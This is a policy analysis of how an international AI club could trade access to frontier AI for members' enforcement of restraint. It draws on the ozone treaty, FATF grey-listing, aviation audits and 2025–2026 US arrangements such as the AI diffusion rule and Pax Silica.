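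Two of the treaty's rules could still be useful. One is that the treaty could take effect only after countries responsible for a set share of the dangerous activity had joined. An AI treaty could set the threshold at two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that the United States has 75 percent, so it could meet that threshold without China, and no group could meet it without the United States. To require China as well, the threshold would have to exceed 85 percent, and either country could then keep the treaty from taking effect.

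The other is the power to tighten limits by vote. Two-thirds of the Protocol's members, including majorities of both the industrial and the developing countries, can adjust the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member six months later. Members used this power to turn a 50 percent cut in the main CFCs by 1999 into a complete phaseout by 1996 for industrial countries. A limit on training runs would need similar tightening as training methods improved, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on the size of its own models.

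### What members did not have to do

The Protocol required each country to control its own chemicals and its own trade. If an outsider made CFCs for its own people, members had no duty to find the factories, shut them down or impose wider sanctions. The exemption for outsiders that followed the rules came closest to trading access for enforcement, because an outsider had to apply the trade ban itself to keep its own trade. Even then, it only had to stop trading certain goods across its own border. Victor noted in 1996 that nobody yet knew whether members were applying the ban.

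The treaty could succeed on these terms because ozone loss depends on the total quantity of chemicals released, so a few small holdouts could not undo everyone else's work. Room for cheating was limited, however. DeSombre quotes an American government scientist who warned that a cheating rate of 10 percent could keep CFC levels from falling. If one hidden AI project could undo everyone else's restraint, members would need to do much more than withhold supplies, and the Protocol provides no evidence that trade and payments would persuade them to do it.

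## Judging whether a member has done its share

For a club to withdraw AI access from a member that has stopped enforcing restraint, someone has to find that the member has stopped, and someone has to act on the finding. These are often different bodies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives civil aviation as an example. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country that falls short, and China and the European Union have related policies.

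Nuclear safeguards divide the work in a similar way, but their second step depends on the UN Security Council, whose process Trager and colleagues call "highly politicized". An AI club needs both steps to work, because a member that expects either to fail can stop enforcing and keep its access.

### What outsiders can check

| Duty | Evidence | How a member could hide a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paying dues | The club's bank account | It could not |
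| Passing an export-control law | The published law | It could not |
| Applying that law | License records, traced shipments, test orders | Officials approve doubtful sales |
| Inspecting its own data centers honestly | A second inspection by outsiders | Inspectors overlook what their government wants hidden |
| Sharing intelligence | Almost none | Its agencies keep back what they know |
| Helping in a crisis | Its conduct once the crisis comes | It promises help that it does not intend to give |

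A club that wants quick findings will be tempted to judge members only on the first two duties, which would leave members free to neglect the rest.

The club can make some of the other duties easier to check. Its inspectors could set up a front company, order chips and see whether export officials refuse. Members could rehearse a crisis, and each could pass in advance the law it would need to freeze a violator's assets. A government might still decline to use that law, but it could not claim that it lacked the power. Intelligence sharing can't be made easier to check in this way, because only a member's own agency knows what it has withheld. The club can encourage members to share intelligence but can't sensibly make access to AI depend on their doing so.

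### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would need laws that meet international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. For example, the country might have to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train such models, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A country too small or poor to build its own regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies but would still have to punish offenders itself.

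Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries chips and other inputs. Harack (2024) distinguishes two versions in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*. In the basic version, each country chooses whether to impose these restrictions. In the strong version, it must write them into its own law before it can be certified.

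The strong version makes enforcement against outsiders a condition of membership. Suppose country A stops regulating its developers and loses its certificate. Country B's law already bars AI trade with uncertified countries, so B's customs officers stop the trade with A. States usually have to organize themselves to punish a violator, but here B's government does not need to make a new decision. To keep trading AI with A, B would have to change its law, which would put at risk its own certificate and therefore its AI trade with everyone else.

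Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would take more political will to launch. It would also be vulnerable to the loss of a large member. If a few key markets left, others might follow, and the agreement could shrink to the basic version or collapse. Expelling a large member would be just as dangerous. If the organization withdrew the American certificate, every other member would have to give up American AI or lose its own certificate, and most would probably abandon the rule.

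The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate while its armed forces trained any model they wanted. The ozone treaty's members abandoned a ban on goods made with CFCs, and this plan's import ban would be just as hard to apply. The export ban is easier to check, but a country may pass the required law and still apply it badly.

### Peer review and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created to set standards against money laundering, has long experience of judging whole countries. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe how it does so:

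1. The country sends its laws, data and other evidence to a team of about five experts, drawn from governments that have volunteered to help.
2. The team visits for about ten working days.
3. The team drafts a report, and the country can dispute its ratings.
4. At least 27 weeks after the visit, all FATF members discuss the report. They have the last word on its contents.

The FATF puts a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" if the country promises to fix them by agreed deadlines. It puts a country that does not cooperate on its "black list" and asks other governments to apply stricter checks or countermeasures. A country leaves the grey list by completing its action plan, as Algeria and Namibia did in June 2026, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026).

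This procedure would suit a review of customs services, which change slowly, but it would be far too slow for investigating a suspected training run. The current round of reviews, which began in late 2025, will take nearly six years. An AI club would need a separate procedure for sending inspectors within days.

### What the lists achieve

Grey-listing works through banks, which often program their systems to treat customers in listed countries as riskier. Some banks then demand more documents and others end the relationship, although grey-listing itself does not forbid any transaction.

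Studies disagree about how much grey-listing costs a country. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) examined 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimate that grey-listing reduces the money flowing in from abroad by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. Lagarda and Verastegui find a fall of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP in a sample of 86 countries. They tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already learned during the review. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, Kida and Paetzold's estimate means a quarterly loss of $760 million, while Lagarda and Verastegui's means $130 million to $260 million. Several earlier studies found little or no effect. Banks can also buy risk profiles of individual customers, so they may learn little from a label on a whole country.

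The evidence that countries change their laws is more consistent. *Globalization, Terrorist Finance, and Global Conflict* (2002) reports that the FATF first threatened nearly twenty jurisdictions with the loss of market access, and that most passed new laws within two years. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism.

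Passing a law is easier than enforcing it. Nearly every country has made money laundering a crime, yet the Panama Papers and other leaks showed banks and law firms routinely breaking the rules. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that being listed by the FATF can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, at a real economic cost. They also caution that their own findings don't show whether listing reduces money laundering. The FATF has responded by judging results as well as laws, and its current round of evaluations puts more weight on results.

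Critics also object that the lists affect mainly poorer countries. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) names 22 places, most of them low- or middle-income countries such as Haiti, Nepal and South Sudan, although Kuwait and Monaco are also included. None of the FATF's founding countries is listed. Poor governments have fewer investigators and may perform worse, so this does not prove bias. But in field experiments, banks in some wealthy countries were among the worst at screening customers, so the list is a poor guide to where the rules fail. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the fall in inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

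An AI club could easily repeat this pattern. It might fail a country with a busy port and few specialists but pass one with frontier developers and a well-staffed regulator, even though the second country would be more likely to produce a dangerous model.

The club would also lack the FATF's many private enforcers. Banks avoid listed countries partly because their own regulators may fine them for handling dirty money. An AI company has no such reason to cut off a listed country unless its government requires it to. The strong version of certification would impose that requirement.

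### How often the club must catch a shirker

In the ten-state model, a member that stops enforcing saves c − b, or 8. If the club catches it and ends its access, it loses (1 − L)v, the part of the benefit that it can't get elsewhere. If p is the chance of being caught and cut off, the member keeps enforcing only when:

p(1 − L)v ≥ c − b

With access worth v = 12 and leakage of L = 0.2, a member that is cut off loses 9.6. The club must therefore catch and punish shirkers with a probability of at least 8 ÷ 9.6, or about 0.83. If inspectors detect nine shirkers in ten and the club acts on nine findings in ten, the probability is only 0.81, and a member still gains by shirking. More valuable access would lower the required probability, to one half if access were worth 20.

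The club may also punish a member that did its share. If this happens with probability q, doing one's share protects access less, and p in the condition becomes p − q.

Suppose inspectors test export offices with disguised orders for chips. A careless office approves half of them, and a diligent one approves 5 percent by mistake.

| Rule for suspension | Careless offices caught | Diligent offices punished | Difference | Enough to deter? |
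|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in three tests | 88% | 14% | 73 points | No |
| Two failures in six tests | 89% | 3% | 86 points | Yes, barely |

The first rule catches enough careless offices but punishes one diligent office in seven. Doubling the number of tests and forgiving a single mistake solves the problem. Six test orders would cost very little compared with the trade at stake, and much less than a second inspection of every data center.

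Slow detection also weakens the threat of losing access. Suppose the club catches every shirker, but a year late. The shirker keeps its access for that year and saves 8. Once outside, it loses access worth 9.6 a year but avoids work costing 8, so it is only 1.6 a year worse off than an honest member. It would have to stay out for five years to lose what it had gained. The club could remove the gain by requiring each member to leave a deposit worth 8, perhaps built up from its first AI dividends, and keeping the deposit of any member it caught shirking.

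### Designing a suspension

An automatic penalty works best when the finding depends only on arithmetic, as with the UN rule on lost votes. When the finding requires judgment, governments that can't vote on the penalty will try to soften the report that triggers it, and the FATF's procedure lets them do so.

One remedy is for an independent panel's finding to stand unless a large majority of members votes to reject it. The World Trade Organization goes further, since its panels' rulings stand unless every member agrees to reject them. Under either rule, an accused country's allies can't protect it just by blocking a vote.

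A total cut-off is hard to use against a member that does most of its share. A country that neglects a quarter of its work saves 2 and risks losing 9.6, so the club needs to punish only about one such failure in five. But the other members may refuse to punish even that many. The country would also have no reason to do the rest of its work if it expected to lose everything anyway.

A threat to take away a quarter of the country's access would be more believable. The country would lose 2.4 if punished and save 2 by falling short, so the club would again have to catch and punish it 83 percent of the time. If the club took half instead, 42 percent would be enough. A moderate penalty that is larger than the offense may therefore deter small failures better than a strictly proportional penalty or a total one.

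Some members will fail because they lack the staff or equipment. The ozone treaty offered help before punishment, and aviation does the same. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. An AI club could suspend the penalty for a member that lacks staff or equipment for as long as it kept to an agreed plan, but should not do so for a country that is hiding a training run.

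Appeals create a conflict between accuracy and speed. If a country keeps its access during a six-month appeal, a guilty country saves 8 by shirking and loses only 4.8 in the first year, so it gains even if it is certain to be caught. If appeals were limited to 30 days, it would lose 8.8, and the club would have to catch and punish 91 percent of shirkers to deter shirking. If access stops during the appeal, an innocent country loses about 0.8 in 30 days. The club could compensate it, which would also give the club a reason to check its evidence carefully.

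Compensation matters because restoring access does not undo all the harm. Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the grey list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships. A hospital that had moved its records to another company's model might not move them back either, in which case the provider would lose a customer for good because of someone else's mistake.

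### The provider as judge

The provider has the most direct control over access, but it has too much at stake to judge fairly. If demand rises sharply after it has promised computing capacity to a partner, it could find the partner in breach and sell that capacity to someone else at a higher price. It could also overlook its largest customer's failures. A provider's government can be just as one-sided, as with the American order of June 2026.

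A safer arrangement would have inspectors establish the facts, a panel that excluded both the provider and the accused decide whether the country had failed, and the provider carry out the decision. Countries with frontier AI may want their own checks as well. In aviation, the US authority assesses other countries' safety oversight alongside the UN agency. Trager and colleagues warn that a similar American program for AI could make the international certificate less valuable, since a country could earn it and still lose access.

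The judges would need reliable evidence from inside AI companies. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Scholefield and colleagues report that developers know their own models best but have a reason to hide bad results. The research they review favors accredited private auditors for routine tests, and government auditors with security clearances for tests that require access to a model's inner workings.

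Those government auditors may be able to examine only models developed in their own country. Other members would then have to accept their results, as Scholefield and colleagues expect. Trager and colleagues would also have home governments inspect frontier companies, because foreign inspectors might learn how to build the models. This protects trade secrets, but the United States and China would each vouch for their own companies. Outsiders could check whether a regulator had enough staff, kept good records and had ever stopped a project, but not whether it had missed a dangerous one.

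Secret intelligence raises a similar problem, because an accused country can't answer evidence it isn't allowed to see. The International Atomic Energy Agency accepts secret intelligence from governments, limits access to a few staff and checks it independently. An AI club could let such intelligence trigger an inspection but base any suspension on what the inspectors found. If a country refused to admit the inspectors, the refusal would itself be a violation that everyone could see.

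### People who depend on the service

A suspension punishes a government by harming people who had no part in its decision. Lagarda and Verastegui cite evidence that countries on the FATF's grey list receive less development aid. The FATF has tried to limit this kind of harm. It put Myanmar on its black list in 2022 but asked governments not to let the extra checks disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or money that workers send home, according to Hello Banker's *FATF issues updated list of high risk and monitored jurisdictions October 2025* (2025).

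An AI club could likewise exempt hospitals, emergency services and cyber defense. It would have to run their AI access separately, or a ministry could use a hospital's account for its own work. Exemptions also weaken the threat of losing access, because a member that shirks keeps part of the benefit. If it keeps 1 of the 12 units of benefit that access brings, the club must catch and punish shirkers 91 percent of the time. If it keeps 2, the club must do so every time.

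A club with that little room would do better to choose, from the start, penalties that spare the public. Stopping the AI dividend would reduce the government's income, and refusing new chips would slow its plans, but neither would switch off a system that a clinic was already using.

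## Access traded for technology controls in US-led arrangements

The United States already gives governments easier access to some advanced technology if they have export controls like its own, which are meant to keep that technology from rivals, above all China. These arrangements can show whether governments will control their exports in return for access. But none of them requires a member to restrain its own AI development, so they can't show whether governments would accept that.

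### Exemptions for matching controls

Western governments used to agree on which goods to control mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes Russia and decides by consensus. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the group could rarely agree on new items, so some members began adopting identical controls outside the group.

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export quantum computers, certain chipmaking machines and the know-how for the newest kind of transistor. It also rewarded countries with equivalent rules by creating an exception, called Implemented Export Controls, that lets exporters ship to them without applying for a license. The department publishes a table of eligible countries for each item, so a country that controls quantum computers but not chipmaking machines gets the exception only for quantum computers.

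A government can see exactly which rule it has to enact, whereas most AI proposals are less specific. But the exception only requires a country to have the rule, so a country could qualify even if its customs officers applied it badly. The exception also probably persuaded few governments to adopt controls. Spain had restricted exports of quantum computers in 2023, and France and the United Kingdom did so in early 2024, months before the United States announced the exception.

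Japan and the Netherlands came under more pressure. In January 2023 both agreed to limit sales of chipmaking machines to China. Japan's license requirements took effect that July and the Netherlands' that September. In December 2024 Washington extended its own controls to foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for China, but exempted equipment shipped from about 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. Japanese and Dutch officials could therefore keep deciding which of their own companies' machines to license. They had acted before the exemption existed, but Washington could have threatened to extend its controls to their equipment at any time.

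The clearest exchange of access for controls involves weapons. Under AUKUS, a 2021 defense pact, the United States and the United Kingdom are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and all three countries share other military technology, including AI. American companies normally need a license to export military technology. In December 2023 Congress allowed an exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom, provided the US government first certified that their export controls were comparable to US controls.

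Australia passed the necessary law in March 2024. Anyone who gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside Australia without a permit can now go to prison for up to ten years, though citizens of many friendly countries are exempt. The State Department declined to certify either ally in April but certified both in August. The exemption began on September 1, the day Australia's law took effect. The Australian government estimated that more than 70 percent of the American defense exports covered by these rules would no longer need a license.

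Australia changed its criminal law to gain access to US technology, and the United States withheld the benefit until it had done so. However, Australia was an unusually willing partner because it was already a close ally and wanted the submarines. The United States also still requires licenses for a list of especially sensitive technologies.

### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to apply a similar idea to AI chips. Its AI diffusion rule divided countries into three tiers.

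| Tier | Countries | Access to American AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

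The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, but not the use of those models over the internet.

The White House offered to double a second-tier country's cap to about 100,000 chips if its government signed an agreement aligning its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policies with American ones. No other government offer has come as close to trading AI chips for enforcement.

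The offer was weak because most second-tier countries would never have bought even the first 50,000 H100s, let alone another 50,000, which would cost about $1.6 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give. The few that wanted more had another way to get them. An American cloud company with the right approval could keep up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one second-tier country, so a company with a million H100s could put 70,000 in the Emirates even if the Emirati government signed nothing.

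The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Since the caps never took effect, no government had to decide whether a higher cap was worth the conditions attached to it.

Washington then turned to separate deals. That same week, the White House announced that the United Arab Emirates would bring its national security rules closer to American ones and guard against the diversion of American technology. The Emirates would also finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those they built at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, an Emirati company, of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on strict security and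 reporting conditions. The Emirates seem to have traded better controls for chips, but they also offered heavy investment, and the public terms don't show which mattered more.

Malaysia, which had less to invest, began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips in July 2025, soon after reports that Washington planned to restrict Malaysian chip purchases. That October, under the threat of higher tariffs, it signed a trade agreement promising to align with American export controls. The tariffs worked much as they do in Nordhaus's climate club, where the penalty need not resemble the offense. But in November 2026 the new American rule on remote access still required exporters to get licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, which gives other governments considering similar permits less reason to expect a reward.

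### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, factories and chips that AI depends on. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists the first seven signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India joined on February 20, 2026 (Bloomberg, *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories.

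Members sign the *Pax Silica Declaration*, in which they "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to all the technology behind the AI economy. The declaration lists frontier models among the areas for partnership. In the next paragraph, members recognize the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement" of their policies to protect sensitive technology.

The declaration covers both access to AI and technology controls but does not make one conditional on the other. A member that let chips through to China would not lose access, and a member that enforced the controls well would gain no right to it. The word "endeavor" also commits the United States to very little. The United States could withhold its best models from every other member without breaking the agreement, and it did so six months later.

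The second Pax Silica summit took place in Washington in June 2026, less than two weeks after the order that shut foreigners out of Anthropic's newest models. Ten more signatories joined around the time of the summit: the European Union and three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries, including Argentina and Panama, and Kazakhstan. This brought the total to 24 signatories, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

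These governments presumably did not expect signing to restore their access at once. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) lists stronger supply chains, closer coordination with allies and new opportunities for European business as reasons for signing, but not access to frontier models. The Commission may have privately hoped for access, but the declaration gave it no way to claim any.

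At the summit, 35 countries also signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. A club formed to restrain AI would have to ask its members for nearly the opposite commitment.

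The most definite condition so far concerns members' other partnerships. The draft American letter would bar them from "duplicative initiatives", which would limit their dealings with rival groups but would not require them to stop any chip smuggling.

### Pax Pass

Helberg also announced Pax Pass, a system to speed up shipments of AI equipment through Panama. Shippers would supply digitally verified cargo records, and software would compare these with customs declarations and other data to identify suspicious shipments. Approved cargo would move through faster, leaving inspectors more time for the rest. Bean argues in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the data could also help enforce export controls on AI chips.

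This offer of faster processing is closer to a real exchange than anything in the declaration, because a shipper that withheld its records would not qualify. The benefit is also easy to withhold from one company without harming others. But it only saves shippers time at a port and doesn't give any government access to AI.

Bean, who supports Pax Silica, notes that a second phase could include countries that have not joined, such as Indonesia. Countries would then not need to sign the declaration to get faster shipping. That may not matter, since a port's shared records help enforcement more than a signature from a government that shares nothing.

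Funding is also uncertain. In August 2026 the State Department offered up to $50 million for the Panama pilot and possible expansion, and gave applicants eight days to apply. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that anyone had received an award by November 17. The department had announced in March that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times found no records showing how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

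### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed a further declaration on protecting technology. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to Open Magazine, Helberg told the Financial Times that the knowledge, machine and port behind a single chip may all be in different countries. One careless country could therefore undo the others' controls.

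According to a State Department release described in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the members agreed on what they need to protect. The first category is sensitive technology, meaning goods, software, materials and knowledge that could give a hostile actor military, intelligence or economic power. The second is infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks. They also proposed five working groups:

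- policies that favor innovation
- the use of advanced AI across the economy
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure industrial and shipping hubs
- security and resilience

The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own policies on sensitive technology. It sets no minimum standard for those policies, and Bureaucracy Times notes that it leaves open how they are implemented. A member could therefore attend all five working groups without changing its border controls on technology.

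The release describes all this as protecting the supply chains of a coming "Super Intelligence" era. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would use many of the same controls on chips to prevent superintelligence. Governments could use the same customs records and trained officials to enforce a limit if they ever agreed to one, but these ten governments aim to build the technology faster and more safely than their rivals.

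Five of the ten signatories (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) were in the second tier of the diffusion rule. They now help define which technology to protect, instead of accepting an American cap on how much of it they can buy. But membership does not guarantee access to chips, since Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed in San Francisco, yet the American rule of the same month requires licenses for advanced chips going there.

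### The talks on "trusted partners"

The June 2026 shutdown led allies to ask for guaranteed access to frontier models. At the G7 summit in France a few days later, delegates discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the American ban. According to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), one diplomat said these could be countries or companies. Andrea Renda, a policy researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" by the unequal treatment.

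French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks on broadening access to American AI. He argued that wider access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reported that partners would use the models to strengthen their cyber defenses. The leaders' joint statement asked officials to study AI's effects on finance, productivity and jobs. None of these reports mentions a duty to enforce export controls in return for access.

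Europeans wanted Claude Mythos most of all, because it can find flaws in critical software before criminals do. Before NATO's Ankara summit that July, Stanciuc reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) that only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, had at first been able to evaluate the model. EU institutions were openly demanding access. The export controls had ended a week earlier, but the Commerce Department kept the power to restrict access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

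The EU had access to Mythos by September, less than three months after it joined Pax Silica, but the evidence suggests that this was not a trade. While the EU was negotiating with Anthropic for a place in Project Glasswing, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". The declaration the EU had signed also required no new controls.

Even Britain's early access depends on Washington. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, so it offers something useful in return for access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute did. One reason given was that the companies are American, which Britain can't change by doing more testing.

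### Criteria that nobody can read

The June executive order on frontier AI provided for "trusted partners" to get new models early. The White House completed its framework for this in August but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. In September, even companies trying to join the program were confused about it, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. The administration was still refusing to release information about the program in early November.

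By December 2026 no foreign government had a public list of steps that would earn it access. Secrecy is reasonable where it hides how the US government tests models for hacking skills, but it also makes the offer of access much less useful as a reward. Suppose a government in the ten-state model thinks better export controls would raise its chance of access from 50 to 60 percent. The controls would add only 1.2 to its payoff through expected access and subtract 8, so it would do better to put its effort into lobbying.

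Some of the same allies are cooperating on safety without the United States. On November 9, leaders of nine countries, including Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration in Paris with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits them to work on shared methods for testing frontier models and better reporting of serious incidents. Companies also promise to be able to shut down the models they control. These promises are closer to restraint than anything in Pax Silica, but the declaration sets no terms for access to models. Only Japan and the United Kingdom signed both this declaration and the one in San Francisco six days later.

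### What supporters, partners and critics want

Supporters see Pax Silica as a practical way to combine different countries' strengths. Bean considers it the best available group for preserving American technological leadership, but concedes that critics call it unfocused, non-binding and centered on the United States. He warns that it won't keep partners away from Chinese technology unless it offers them clear benefits. He wants new factories, mineral purchases and money from Congress, none of which would depend on how well a partner enforces its controls.

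Partners also want a say in the controls. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help set them, so that everyone applies similar standards and none are "imposed". The demand is reasonable, since his government must enforce those standards against its own customers. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments are deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American companies where they can, and build alternatives where they can't. Cohere has an interest in saying this because it sells such alternatives, but the claim fits Europe's behavior since June.

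Joining can also reduce a government's support at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. The Philippine government would contribute land and labor but have little to show its voters in return if American models remained subject to sudden orders.

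Chinese critics object to the whole project. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and lose American companies customers. The point about lost customers is sound, because an exporter that withholds a chip may not find another buyer for it. Slower innovation would be a drawback for Helberg's coalition but an advantage for one that wanted to restrain AI. Such a coalition would also need China's cooperation, which would be hard to win if the group were built to exclude China.

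### Has access changed anyone's enforcement?

Governments have tightened their controls in return for access to US military technology. Australia rewrote its export control law for AUKUS, and the failed certification of April 2024 showed that the United States would not grant access in advance. The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia promised or adopted stricter controls on AI chips, and access was one of several motives. There is no public evidence that any government has tightened its enforcement to get access to a frontier model.

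One explanation is that allies doubt the value of access that Washington can withdraw without notice. Another is that nobody has asked them for enforcement. For the AUKUS exemption, American law set a test, the benefit was known, and officials decided whether each ally had passed. Washington could offer the same for AI models by publishing the controls it wants and guaranteeing access to governments that adopt them. It would then have to keep supplying any partner that met the test, even one that refused a different request, such as the use of a military base.
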